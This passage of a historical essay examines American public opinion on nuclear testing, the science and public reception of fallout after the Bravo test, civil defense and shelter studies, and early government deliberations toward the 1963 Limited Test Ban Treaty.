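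By the first half of 1961 majorities again favored testing, even though the Soviet Union had not yet resumed. Opinion may have shifted as the talks dragged on, but the questions had also changed. In March 1960 the Minnesota pollsters, who had just asked about the advantages and disadvantages of resuming tests, said only that the government had carried out none for more than a year. In January 1961 they practically supplied a reason for testing by explaining that the United States had stopped in the hope of a treaty and that nobody had signed one, before asking what the country should do "in view of that."

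Another possible explanation is that people supported whatever the government was doing. They wanted to go ahead with tests in 1954, opposed restarting them in 1960, and approved once the government had restarted them in 1961. Graham rejects this explanation because most people knew about testing and fallout, but well-informed people can defer to a president too. Better evidence against it is that the public was twice ahead of official policy. In 1955, most people favored an agreement that Eisenhower opposed, and in early 1961, most wanted tests that Kennedy was holding back.

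On balance, Graham explains the swings better, because much of the apparent volatility comes from mixing the two issues. But Rosi was right that answers about testing itself changed a good deal, and they changed most when the Soviet Union or the US government did something new.

### Interest, asked two ways

Historians have described intense public alarm about fallout in the 1950s. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, wrote of a nationwide "full-blown fallout scare." Whether the polls support this depends on how pollsters measured interest.

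Few people mentioned nuclear testing in answer to open questions, which let them name any subject. When Gallup asked in 1959 what the most important problem facing the country was, 1 percent mentioned testing in February, April and July, and 3 percent did in September. The figure was between 1 and 5 percent across all the open questions that Graham found. More people expressed interest in testing when closed questions named it and asked how much they cared about it. The average on those questions was 34 percent, and results ranged from 17 to 60 percent.

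The closest comparison comes from the autumn of 1956. About 5 percent of respondents mentioned disarmament or bomb tests when asked to name the election issues that mattered. When Minnesota pollsters asked people directly whether the hydrogen bomb tests were a major issue for them personally, 17 percent said yes.

Answers to closed questions also depend on what else is on the list and how pollsters describe the subject. In March 1955, 46 percent said they took a great deal of interest in the hydrogen bomb tests, compared with 36 percent for the crisis over Formosa (now Taiwan) and 20 percent for the United Nations. The 60 percent came from an April 1957 survey about science news, which asked people whether they would want to read about the effects of atomic bombs on human beings, including whether tests might harm their health. By comparison, 70 percent wanted stories about new treatments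 for disease and 22 percent wanted stories about space travel. The question about atomic bombs may have measured people's interest in their health more than any concern about arms control.

Open questions measure salience better than closed ones, and the answers to them suggest that few Americans thought about nuclear testing from day to day. Answers to the closed questions show that many would pay attention when someone raised the issue. Organizers could use that, but a politician who read only the open questions had little reason to expect the issue to win votes.

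### The Cuban Missile Crisis

October 1962 is the obvious time to look for mass panic over nuclear war in the United States. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, compared the familiar stories of terror with surveys from before, during and after the crisis. The most detailed survey data came from two Illinois communities, where NORC interviewed 1,126 people in spring 1962 and 547 of them again between October 27 and November 4.

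After the crisis began, 65 percent of people said they had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout during the previous week, up from just over a quarter in the spring. About 35 percent described themselves as very worried, while 30 percent were not particularly worried. But only 11.5 percent had changed anything they did because of Cuba, and about 4 percent had done something to improve their safety or chances of survival. People reported fewer good feelings and more drinking than in the spring, but hardly more bad feelings, and fewer had been thinking about death (29 percent, down from 37).

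Smith concludes that the public worried without panicking. The timing of the interviews weakens this a little, because the two governments settled the crisis on October 28, the second day of interviewing, and many respondents answered after the worst had passed. That may be why 45 percent thought the chance of war had gone down and only 28 percent thought it had gone up. There are no national figures on fear of war from the most dangerous week, and two communities in Illinois may not have resembled Washington or Miami. Still, anyone who had fled or stockpiled food a few days earlier would surely have remembered it, so the finding about behavior is more reliable than the findings about mood.

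The danger also did not make Americans eager to attack. Within hours of Kennedy's speech on October 22, Gallup reached 553 adults who had heard it, and 84 percent approved of his decision to blockade Cuba. But support for sending troops to overthrow Fidel Castro was 24 percent in 1961, 23 percent in September 1962 and 20 percent in February 1963. In the September poll, 51 percent thought an invasion would probably lead to all-out war with the Soviet Union. Only 19 percent of that group favored invading, compared with 36 percent of those who thought such a war unlikely. Fear of escalation may have restrained people, but those who already opposed an invasion may also have been quicker to see its dangers.

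The fear did not last. The share of Americans who expected another world war within five years fell from 53 percent in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, to 24 percent in April 1963, one of the lowest readings of the 1950s and 1960s. Graham also finds little sign that the missile crisis changed public opinion on a test ban. The three governments therefore signed the treaty when the American public was less afraid of war than it had been for several years. If the crisis helped produce the treaty, it probably did so more through its effect on Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, than through any lasting public alarm.

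### Does a certain level of support change policy?

Graham argues that public opinion influenced arms control, and that its influence depended on the size of the majority. He divides support into five levels.

| Support | Graham's name for it | Expected effect | Example from the test ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Plurality | Leaders rarely respond | None given |
| 50–59% | Majority | A popular president can ignore it, but opponents gain an opening | Eisenhower and Kennedy keep the moratorium |
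| 60–69% | Consensus | Policy shifts even against powerful agencies | Eisenhower pursues a negotiated ban |
| 70–79% | Preponderance | The government complies and opponents hold back | The Senate approves the 1963 treaty |
| 80% and over | Virtual unanimity | Opposition collapses | Kennedy resumes testing in 1961 |

Graham placed the middle level near two-thirds to match the Senate's rule for approving treaties. That is a sensible starting point, but senators represent states of very different sizes, so 65 percent public support could mean many more or fewer than 65 votes. Other researchers he cites had set the threshold for a consensus at 68 or 70 percent.

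The September 1961 poll cannot show that public opinion left Kennedy no choice but to resume nuclear testing. In that poll, 89 percent of respondents approved of new American tests, but they answered after Kennedy had announced the tests and the first had taken place. Beforehand, Gallup had found only a majority in favor in several large cities. The Soviet tests had also given Kennedy a strong reason of his own to resume.

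The level of public support also does not explain when Eisenhower changed his mind. About 65 percent favored an agreement in 1955 and again when he moved toward one in 1957 and 1958. If that much support was enough to overcome the military and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, it should have worked in 1955. Graham acknowledges that other things had changed by the time he moved, including the discovery that large bombs could be tested underground and the departure of officials who opposed a ban. Those changes explain the timing.

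The moratorium is a worse fit, since most people seem to have wanted it to continue.

The level of support also depends on which polls are averaged. Graham calculated average support for an agreement at 67 percent, which he calls a consensus. When he removed three questions whose wording he thought had lowered the result, the average rose to 73 percent, which he calls a preponderance. His reasons are plausible, since one question presented the ban as a Russian proposal and another tied it to support for Senator Barry Goldwater, who opposed the treaty. But these polls are not precise enough for a theory that makes different predictions at 67 and 73 percent.

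A majority of this size also did not get what it had apparently asked for. NORC had asked about an agreement to stop all further hydrogen bomb tests, but the 1963 treaty allowed them to continue underground. Graham attributes this to Kennedy not knowing how popular a negotiated ban was until he had already settled for a limited one. That may be true, and Graham's general theory does include leaders' knowledge of opinion and the skill of campaigners. But including these factors makes the theory difficult to refute, because when a large majority does not get its way, the failure can be attributed to someone misreading the polls or arguing the case badly instead of counting against the threshold.

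Graham drew up these levels while studying four arms control cases and then used the same cases to illustrate them, so there is a serious risk that he fitted the thresholds to outcomes he already knew. A fair test would set the levels in advance and apply them to other treaties, using only polls taken before each decision. The comprehensive test ban that the Senate rejected in 1999 would be a good first case. Without such a test, the evidence supports a looser version of his claim, that a president finds it easier to pursue an agreement when a large and steady majority wants one, especially if the president knows about that support.

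## The science and spread of the fallout scare

By April 1957, about half of Americans thought fallout from nuclear tests was a real danger. They were plainly right about people who lived near the test sites. For most Americans the risk was probably real but small, and scientists argued for years about how small it was.

### The Bravo test

The United States set off the Bravo device on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, then under US trusteeship. The explosion vaporized some ten million tons of sand, coral and water, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024). When a bomb explodes high in the air, its radioactive material settles slowly as fine dust and loses most of its radioactivity before it lands. Bravo's fireball touched the surface, so much of its debris was heavy enough to fall within hours, while it was still intensely radioactive.

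The explosion was also two and a half times as powerful as planners had expected, and the wind carried the cloud east over inhabited atolls. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), said in a March 31 press release, *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954), that the wind had not followed the forecast. But the task force had some warning. By midnight before the test, according to *The Bravo Accident*, light and variable winds had raised the chance of fallout in the wrong place, and the task force ordered its ships 50 miles farther out to sea but left the islanders where they were.

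A gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation, is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. A whole-body CT scan gives about 0.015 to 0.02 Gy, while a sudden dose of 4 Gy kills almost half the people who receive it. The doses below are estimates by Steven Simon and two colleagues at the National Cancer Institute in American Scientist (2006). The fishing boat's position and the time the fallout reached it come from the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

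| Place | Distance from the test | Fallout began after | People | Dose from outside the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lucky Dragon* | about 130 km | 1.5 hours | 23 Japanese fishermen | 1.7–6 Gy |
| Ailinginae | 135 km | 3.5 hours | 18 islanders | 1.4 Gy |
| Rongelap | 200 km | 5.5 hours | 64 islanders | 2 Gy |
| Rongerik | 240 km | 8 hours | 28 US weathermen | 2.9 Gy |
| Utrik | farther east | 22 hours | 167 islanders | 0.2 Gy |

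The islanders also swallowed radioactive iodine that had settled on their food and cooking utensils, and it collected in their thyroid glands. On Rongelap, an adult's thyroid received several tens of grays and a one-year-old's received more than 100. The fishermen took 14 days to sail home and received about half their dose on the first day. One of them died months later, and Burr and Montford conclude that radiation certainly contributed to his death.

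The boat's return made the accident an international scandal. On March 11 the AEC had announced only that it had moved some islanders and Americans as a precaution during "routine" tests, and that all were well. The AEC could control access to the islanders, who were at a US naval base, but not to a fishing crew in a Japanese hospital. Time's *The Ashes of Death* reported that the Japanese government had begun tracing the boat's catch, fish prices had collapsed and shops had sold out of Geiger counters. On April 2 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

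### From fallout to milk and teeth

Americans far from any test site worried most about strontium-90. Large bombs threw it high enough to come down over much of the world. It settled on grass, and plants also absorbed some from the soil through their roots. Because strontium is chemically similar to calcium, it passed from the grass cows ate into their milk, and then into the growing bones and teeth of children who drank the milk. Strontium-90 takes almost 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, so it can irradiate the bone marrow, where blood cells form, for decades.

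The AEC measured strontium-90 in bones from autopsies, in some cases without asking the families, but few people outside the government knew about this. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal *Nature* that scientists collect baby teeth instead. Teeth take up strontium as they form and retain it, and children lose their baby teeth anyway.

A few months later a citizens' group in St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, began collecting baby teeth and testing them for strontium-90 with scientists from Washington University. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries, churches and dentists, and each child who sent a tooth received a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science." *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports that the survey had collected more than 300,000 teeth by 1970. Children born in 1963 had, on average, about 50 times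 as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

Any differences between families who sent in teeth and those who didn't could hardly explain a 50-fold rise. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because children born in 1950 had very little strontium-90 to begin with. It also can't have influenced the 1963 treaty, since children born that year didn't lose their baby teeth until several years later. Before the treaty, the public had a November 1961 report in *Science* that showed strontium-90 rising steadily in children born during the 1950s, according to the wiki article *Baby Tooth Survey*. Eric Reiss, a Washington University physician, presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of the treaty.

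The survey measured exposure and did not follow the children's health. In 2001 the university found 85,000 unused teeth and gave them to a group that Mangano directs. The group found that teeth from people who had died of cancer by age 50 contained more than twice as much strontium-90 as teeth from healthy people. Mangano says this result is not yet conclusive.

### Why experts disagreed

Scientists in the 1950s knew that large doses of radiation cause cancer. They did not know whether very small doses do. If the risk is proportional to the dose however small the dose is, then

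extra deaths = number of people × average dose × risk per unit of dose.

If there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, and nearly everyone's dose is below it, the answer is close to zero.

According to the CDC and National Cancer Institute's *A Feasibility Study of the Health Consequences to the American Population* (2001), a progress report to Congress, about 3.8 million people were born in the United States in 1951, and radioactive material that entered their bodies, including strontium-90, raised their average risk of dying of leukemia by 1 in 220,000. That works out to about 17 deaths.

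A parent might reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 220,000, but across 3.8 million people that risk amounts to about 17 deaths, and a citizen might reasonably object to a policy that kills 17 people. Counting deaths could not show whether the policy caused those 17, because about 1 percent of people, or roughly 38,000 of the 3.8 million, develop leukemia anyway, and no study could detect 17 more.

Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, and Edward Teller, a physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, debated these questions on a San Francisco television station in February 1958. Teller and Albert Latter had already written that worldwide fallout was as dangerous as being an ounce overweight and that small doses of radiation might be helpful. In the debate, Teller argued that nobody had proved fallout harmful, and that any harm was minor compared with a nuclear war, which testing helped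 to deter. Pauling replied that even low doses could damage health. The philosopher Sidney Hook, who sided with Teller, called such effects part of "the tragic costs of freedom." Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* concludes that Hook's argument won the debate but that Pauling was right about the health risks.

Hook's argument shows why better data might not have ended the dispute. Two people could agree on 17 deaths and still disagree about whether the tests were worth those deaths.

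Scientists also disagreed about genetic damage, which was the earliest health concern about fallout. That fear seems to have been exaggerated. Decades of research on atomic bomb survivors and people exposed to medical X-rays have found no inherited effects, according to American Scientist. Cancer turned out to be the main long-term danger.

### The estimates of the 1950s and later ones

Some warnings in the 1950s went well beyond what later research supports. In November 1956 Newsweek wrote that testing might already have released enough strontium-90 to "doom countless of the world's children to inescapable and incurable cancer." The CDC and National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout would cause fewer than 1,000 extra cancer deaths among Americans born in 1951, the group they expected it to harm most. About 760,000 people in that group would die of cancer even without fallout.

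The reassurances included worse errors. Willard Libby, a chemist and member of the AEC, claimed that fallout could increase 15,000 times without hazard. If risk is proportional to dose, that increase would raise a 1 in 220,000 risk of fatal leukemia to 7 percent. This calculation may be unfair to Libby, because much of the exposure came after the mid-1950s. But even if only a tenth of it had occurred when he spoke, the same calculation gives about 26,000 deaths among people born in 1951 alone.

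The estimates in American Scientist show how much the danger depended on where people lived and which organ the radiation reached.

| Group and illness | Extra cases from fallout | Cases expected without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all cancers from radiation outside the body | 22,000 | 60 million | 0.04% |
| United States, leukemia deaths | 1,800 | 1.5 million | 0.1% |
| United States, thyroid cancer from Nevada tests | 49,000 | 400,000 | 12% |
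| Marshall Islands, thyroid cancer | 219 | 126 | 174% |
| Marshall Islands, cancers other than thyroid and leukemia | 162 | 5,400 | 3% |

The figure for American thyroid cancers from fallout is very uncertain, ranging from 11,300 to 212,000. These cancers came from iodine-131. Like strontium-90, it settles on pasture and reaches people through milk, but it collects in the thyroid and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Strontium-90 got more publicity, but iodine-131 probably caused more cancers in the United States. Fewer than one in ten thyroid cancers is fatal.

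The best-known estimate, some 11,000 American deaths, comes from the 22,000 cancers in the first row, about half of which would be fatal. The CDC and National Cancer Institute called it preliminary. It covers everyone who lived in the country at any time from 1951 to 2000 and counts only radiation from outside the body. The agencies estimated another 550 deaths from leukemia caused by radioactive material inside the body. A summary of the National Research Council's *Exposure of the American Population to Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2003) attributes most of the 11,000 deaths to thyroid cancer, but the agencies' study estimated thyroid cancers separately.

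Adding the fatal thyroid cancers, at most about 4,900 if the central estimate is right, brings the total to roughly 16,000. IEER, a US research institute that has criticized the government's handling of fallout, estimates about 17,000. All these totals assume that low doses carry some risk. They are large enough to make fallout a serious public health problem, though a tiny share of American cancer deaths.

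### The AEC's reassurances

Strauss told the public in March 1954 that the 236 islanders the AEC had evacuated appeared to him "well and happy," and that doctors expected no illness among them. He said the fishermen's skin lesions were probably caused by chemicals in the coral, not radioactivity, although he admitted that Japan had not yet let American doctors examine the men properly. At the press conference that day he also said that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, which is unlikely to have reassured the public.

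In February 1955, the AEC published a fuller account, *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*. It disclosed that Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have needed to shelter or evacuate to survive. But it also said that strontium-90 in the soil would have to increase "many thousand times" before anyone noticed an effect, and that the average American had received about as much radiation from all tests so far as from one chest X-ray.

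The X-ray comparison was fair as an average. It implied a dose of about 0.001 Gy, and the CDC and National Cancer Institute later put the average dose from outside the body at 0.0012 Gy for all tests through 1962. But individual doses varied widely. According to estimates in American Scientist, a girl born in St. George, Utah, in 1951 received about 0.3 Gy to the thyroid from the Nevada tests if she drank cow's milk, about 2 Gy if she drank goat's milk, and about 0.04 Gy if she drank no milk. In its report, the AEC called the iodine that all tests up to then had dropped outside the test areas insignificant, but it estimated iodine exposure only for the spring 1954 tests in the Pacific.

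A warning about milk could therefore have spared some children most of their dose. IEER argues that for most of the years of testing in Nevada, the AEC knew contaminated milk was dangerous. Burr and Montford likewise write that the AEC denied any harm and attacked its critics while its own studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food.

The damage these statements did to public trust is hard to separate from the effect of the tests themselves. The 1955 report came out just as a new series of Nevada tests was beginning, and the controversy grew. Distrust showed most clearly in people's actions. Thousands of families in St. Louis helped gather measurements independent of the AEC, and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957 to oppose testing, grew to 150 chapters.

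Independent experts were not always easy to find. In Britain, many members of the main association of nuclear scientists had worked for the government. Laucht (2015) describes their struggle to be both neutral experts and responsible citizens in *Scientists, the Public, the State, and the Debate*. Newspaper readers and television viewers had to choose between scientists who contradicted each other. In 1963, Sidney Kraus and colleagues published a study of how individuals reacted to the controversy.

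### A measurable danger with a specific remedy

Nobody can measure the likelihood of nuclear war, but a laboratory could find fallout in milk or in a tooth. Scientists could measure exposure far better than harm, but exposure was enough to show parents that distant explosions had put radioactive material into their own children. Magazines wrote about fallout as a concern for parents. In July 1960, for example, Parents' Magazine ran an article called "Will Radiation Harm Your Child?"

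The remedy was equally specific, since new fallout would nearly stop if governments stopped testing in the atmosphere. Researchers in Czechoslovakia, West Germany, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Britain also tested baby teeth, and Mangano reports that strontium-90 rose sharply in all six countries during the years of testing and fell sharply after the 1963 treaty. Governments could end atmospheric testing without disarming, because they could test underground instead.

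## Civil defense campaigns and studies of their effects

While the AEC was assuring Americans that fallout from tests would not hurt them, the Federal Civil Defense Administration, created in 1951, wanted them to be frightened enough of nuclear war to train, store food and learn the warning signals. But people who became too frightened might decide that preparing was pointless, or that no policy was worth the risk of a nuclear war.

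Oakes (1993), in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, used planners' papers and cabinet minutes to explain why officials cared so much about this balance. The United States hoped to deter a Soviet attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, which required a public willing to risk nuclear war. Planners reasoned that Americans would accept that risk only if they believed they could survive a war, and civil defense was supposed to convince them that they could. In 1952 the agency sent three convoys of trucks around the country with models of bombed cities and advice on self-protection, and 1.1 million people came to see them. Oakes's later book, *The Imaginary War* (1995), describes civil defense as partly a system for controlling fear.

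Officials worried about panic too. Ghamari-Tabrizi's *Death and Resurrection in the Early Cold War* reports that in 1950 Frank Fremont-Smith, the medical director of a New York foundation, told an Army conference that the country was "relatively ripe for a panic reaction." The best evidence at the time was more reassuring. US surveys after the Second World War had found that German civilians kept working efficiently under repeated bombing, and that thousands of people returned to Hiroshima the day after the attack to look for relatives.

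In 1956 Fremont-Smith chaired a group of scientists, doctors and others who advised President Eisenhower on how the public would react to the prospect of mutual destruction. In its top-secret report, the Panel on the Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development (1956) predicted that if people learned only how destructive a war would be, most would want to avoid it whatever the sacrifice, and support for policies that risked nuclear war would weaken. The panel also warned that too many "gory" details would make people apathetic. It recommended discussion groups across the country on national security as a whole, and it expected people who talked about surviving an attack to start asking how to prevent one. This might embarrass leaders at first, but the panel thought it would eventually bring them more support.

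The report shows that some government advisers expected fear of the weapon to restrain policy, but the panel had no direct test of this forecast.

In the film *On the Beach*, released in December 1959, fallout from a nuclear war drifts south until it kills the last survivors, in Australia. Eisenhower's cabinet discussed the film before it opened, and Leo Hoegh, who ran civil defense, objected that it would leave people feeling hopeless and unwilling to prepare.

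*The Fallout Protection Booklet* (Berlo, Bettinghaus and colleagues, 1963) reports that 17 percent of people surveyed in eight cities two years later had seen the film. Most respondents were less pessimistic than its makers. Eighty percent rejected the statement that any exposure to radiation meant certain death. Fifty-four percent rejected the idea that a war would destroy all food and the means of producing it, but 39 percent accepted that idea. These figures combine viewers and non-viewers, so they can't show whether the film made anyone hopeless.

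### Operation Alert

Starting in 1954, the civil defense agency held Operation Alert, a yearly rehearsal for a Soviet attack. The 1955 exercise lasted three days in June and assumed 8.2 million dead, 6.5 million injured and 24 million homeless. Eisenhower and about 15,000 federal employees left Washington for 31 undisclosed sites. The White House set up a press center in Richmond, Virginia, kept reporters away from the sites and gave them news releases and broadcasts. In the 1956 exercise, a hospital in Canton, Ohio, evacuated its building in 45 minutes. Boy Scouts and Girl Scouts were among the people playing its 270 patients.

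The exercises were meant to show that the country could cope with an attack, but they convinced Eisenhower otherwise. At a cabinet meeting on June 17, 1955, he said that the ordinary ways of running the country would not work afterward. The minutes record his view that war would be "an unmitigated catastrophe," and that the Soviet leaders might think twice if they ran a similar test. In January 1956 he read a study of a hypothetical attack and noted in his diary that the damage depended mainly on how many bombs the Soviet Union had, much less on American defenses, and that even a month's warning would hardly help. The only way he saw to reduce the losses was for the United States to attack first, which he ruled out. The agency continued to tell people that they could survive.

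Eisenhower seems to have learned about nuclear danger from Operation Alert, much as Knopf suggested officials might learn about it from preparing for arms talks. But the documents Oakes cites show him losing faith in civil defense, and nothing in them connects this to a treaty. He did not support a test ban until 1957.

Oakes goes further and argues that civil defense was either impossible or unnecessary, because it depended on the roads, water supply and public order that an attack would destroy. This is a good argument against the official promise that normal life would soon resume, but a weaker one against fallout shelters, which might have saved people far from any explosion even if they did nothing for people in the target cities.

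Schools held their own drills, in which children crouched under desks or in corridors and covered their heads. The civil defense program could therefore frighten parents as fallout in milk did, by connecting a distant danger to their own children.

Pacifists in New York had refused to take cover during Operation Alert drills since 1955, and the police had routinely arrested them. Two mothers, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, also protested in 1959, and they organized other parents for the 1960 drill. *The Atomic American* (Robey, 2017) says protesters brought children, playpens and tricycles because they guessed, correctly, that the police would not want to arrest whole families. Robey reports that almost 2,000 people took part across the city. Estimates of the crowd in City Hall Park range from about 500 to 1,000.

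*From Activism to Apathy* argues that the official emphasis on civil defense fed Americans' fear of nuclear war. That is plausible, but the protests show only that the drills angered some people, not how the drills affected the millions who took part or ignored them.

### The shelter rush of 1961

The government kept changing its advice as weapons changed. Officials switched from city bomb shelters to evacuation when hydrogen bombs made the shelters look useless, then to fallout shelters when they realized how far fallout could spread. In 1957 a committee under H. Rowan Gaither recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters. Eisenhower declined, and his administration urged property owners to build their own.

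President Kennedy took up civil defense in 1961. On May 25 he told Congress that the nation had "never squarely faced up to" it. On July 25, during the crisis over Berlin, he said in a televised speech that ignoring civil defense would be "a failure of responsibility." Congress readily approved the extra $207 million he wanted, less than 1 percent of what the Gaither committee had recommended. Many people asked the government for advice, and critics complained that the administration was not ready for the confusion its speeches had caused. The government eventually issued about 35 million booklets.

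Few families built shelters. In December 1961, only 1.4 percent of the people in the eight-city survey had one at home, and another 7 percent had specific plans for one. About half had never thought about it. According to Levine and Modell's *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (1964), the administration had virtually given up on family shelters within half a year of its appeal. It concentrated on finding, marking and stocking shelter space in existing buildings, and Congress would not pay for new public shelters.

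The family shelter campaign had several signs of a panic-driven policy. The United States acted alone, Congress approved the money during a crisis, and the effort faded quickly. But experts had studied and recommended fallout shelters for years before Kennedy's speech, and the work on existing buildings continued after the Berlin crisis eased.

Cost was one reason so few people built shelters. Only 13 percent of those surveyed accepted that an adequate family shelter could cost less than $300, which the researchers counted as the correct answer. The public's doubts had some basis, because a Buffalo newspaper had found in 1960 that a contractor charged about $750 for a shelter the government priced at $225, although people who did the work themselves could spend under $200.

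People also worried that shelters would turn neighbors against each other. Magazines and television dramas depicted shelter owners turning guns on their neighbors, and 59 percent of those surveyed thought an owner would have to defend a shelter against neighbors trying to break in. But most of the owners whom Levine and Modell interviewed expected to let in as many neighbors as they could, and only a small minority approved of using force to keep people out.

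### What the shelter studies found

The Office of Civil Defense paid for both major studies of the episode. Berlo and colleagues, at Michigan State University, designed theirs to measure the effect of the government's *Fallout Protection* booklet. Interviewers telephoned 3,514 people in December 1961, about two weeks before the booklet's public release. In May 1962 the researchers mailed copies to a randomly chosen half of them, then tried to reach everyone again. The 1963 report covers only the first round of interviews, so it doesn't show the booklet's effect. The sample excluded people without telephones.

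The most useful finding is that people who thought war was likely were no more likely than others to be planning a shelter, while people who thought they could protect themselves from fallout were. Of those who thought they could protect themselves, 15 percent had plans to build, compared with 4 percent of those who thought they could not. Plans were also more common among people who believed shelters worked (10 percent) than among those who did not (3 percent). The researchers noted that people may have planned shelters because they believed in them, or come to believe in them while making plans.

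Levine and Modell reported on 1,828 interviews that Columbia University researchers organized in nine northeastern communities from late January to early March 1963. About 1,380 were with a cross-section of residents. The rest included interviews with community leaders, families who had built shelters, and their neighbors. The communities ranged from Chicopee, Massachusetts, next to a bomber base, to Port Jervis, New York, an unlikely target.

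Only three people in the cross-section mentioned shelters when asked about local or national problems, even though the Cuban missile crisis had ended just months earlier. When interviewers raised the subject, about six in ten of those with an opinion favored shelters, and 57 percent of residents wanted public ones in their own community. Three in four wanted them if the federal or state government would pay.

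People who worried about war and thought it probable were the most likely to favor shelters, but as many as half of the unworried who thought war unlikely favored them too. Residents of Port Jervis, the safest town, were the most worried about an attack on the United States and the most favorable to shelters. Interviewers also asked people for their overall opinion of shelters before and after a set of questions about nuclear war, and support was higher the second time. Thinking about war may have caused the increase, but everyone answered the same questions in the same order, so being asked again could have contributed.

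Other results fit less well with the idea that frightened people wanted protection. Parents of young children worried more than other people but were less likely to favor shelters. People who knew more about nuclear matters were also less likely to favor them, presumably because they better understood what an attack would do. Yet the families who built shelters were better informed, richer and better educated than their neighbors.

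The two studies seem to conflict on whether fear made people want to build shelters. In the Columbia study, residents still seriously considering a shelter were much more pessimistic about the chance of war than those who had dropped the idea. But this comparison covers only residents who had seriously considered building, roughly a fifth of those without shelters. The Michigan State study compared all respondents, and it measured whether they thought war was likely rather than how much they worried. Fear may have led people to consider a shelter but not to plan one.

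### Did shelter supporters oppose arms control?

The closest evidence comes from the 76 households in the Columbia study that had shelters. They were more willing than other people to see armed force as a legitimate tool of national policy. They did not favor attacking the Soviet Union first, but they did not want the United States to promise never to do so. When interviewers described a strong world organization that would guarantee limits on the use of force, they supported it as much as everyone else. They were less keen to move money from weapons to medical research, which would not have limited the other side.

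The shelter builders' answers, like those in Graham's polls on testing, depended on whether the other side would be limited too. They suggest that people could prepare for a war and still want international limits. But the evidence is thin, because support for a world organization isn't the same as support for a test ban, and the builders were a small, prosperous group. Most people who favored shelters never built one. They tended to be poorer and less informed than the builders, so the builders' answers don't show what this larger group thought.

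Many Americans must have wanted both shelters and a test ban. Support for an agreement with the Soviet Union averaged 67 percent in Graham's polls, and 57 percent of residents in the nine communities wanted public shelters. If both figures held for the whole country in early 1963, at least 24 percent of Americans favored both. In the eight-city survey, 75 percent of respondents rejected the idea that shelters for everyone would make war more likely.

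Robey, by contrast, argues that Americans learned enough about nuclear war to see that the government could not protect them, so they rejected civil defense and increasingly demanded peace, including a test ban. The evidence comes largely from letters to officials, protest literature and the press. These are good sources for what critics believed, but people who write to a governor about shelters usually feel strongly about them, so their letters may not represent wider public opinion.

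The surveys suggest that most people did not reject the idea of civil defense. Of the residents who had never seriously considered a private shelter, only a third said it was because they opposed the program. Others lacked money or space, or saw no immediate danger. Levine and Modell describe the public mood as passive acceptance, with few active supporters and many critics. Robey may well be right that disappointment with civil defense pushed activists toward a test ban. That disappointment is much less likely to have moved the wider public, which had favored an agreement for years before the shelter rush.

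### Evacuation planning in the 1980s

In 1982 the Reagan administration returned to evacuation, proposing a seven-year, $4.2 billion civil defense program centered on "crisis relocation." This meant moving people from likely targets to the countryside when war seemed close. The plan needed several days' warning, and small towns would have had to house and feed the evacuees. T. K. Jones, a senior Pentagon official, had already told the Los Angeles Times that people could survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and dirt, and the administration's opponents often quoted him.

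Some local governments refused to cooperate. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council rejected evacuation planning and sent residents a booklet about nuclear war instead. This was a marked change from 1963, when community leaders in the Columbia study had seen very few people or groups strongly opposed to shelters. Congress provided much less money than the administration wanted, and the government dropped relocation planning in the mid-1980s.

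The relocation plan probably strengthened the antinuclear movement by giving it something to fight locally. A city council could refuse to draw up an evacuation route, and the debate over that decision brought the effects of nuclear war into town meetings. The 1956 panel had expected discussions of survival to turn into discussions of prevention in much this way. But relocation planning did not create the movement, since activists had launched the nuclear freeze campaign in 1980. The planning also coincided with a large arms buildup and hostile talk between Washington and Moscow, either of which could have attracted many of the same recruits.

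## What government records show about the Limited Test Ban Treaty

By early 1956 President Eisenhower doubted that civil defense could do much for Americans in a nuclear war, and his government had twice studied and rejected a halt to nuclear testing. American records from 1954 to 1963 show that officials often brought up public opinion when they debated testing in private. They worried about opinion abroad more often than opinion at home.

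### How a test ban reached the agenda

Some officials proposed limits on testing before most people had heard of fallout. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had run American weapons research during the Second World War, urged President Truman to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and offer the Soviet Union a ban on such tests. According to Graham, Truman went ahead because the weather would have made a postponement last six months. In February 1954 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a moratorium to President Eisenhower, who refused and approved the Bravo test.

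After Bravo, the idea gained a more powerful supporter in Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. In early April he suggested that the government explore an end to hydrogen bomb tests, according to the *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), an internal government paper. In May Eisenhower told the National Security Council that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot." He complained about the country's reputation, not the health effects of fallout: "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

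The proposal failed within weeks. The Defense Department opposed it, according to the National Security Council's *Proposal for an International Moratorium on Future Tests of Nuclear Weapons*, a record from late May. Merchant (1954), a State Department memo of May 25, reports that Dulles now had doubts too, because a moratorium might slow missile work and weaken American scientists' initiative. In June Dulles recommended against it and the council agreed. That autumn a British diplomat suggested offering the Soviet Union a moratorium purely for propaganda, assuming Moscow would refuse. Dulles rejected this too, and in May 1955 he approved a second study that opposed a halt except as part of a wider disarmament agreement.

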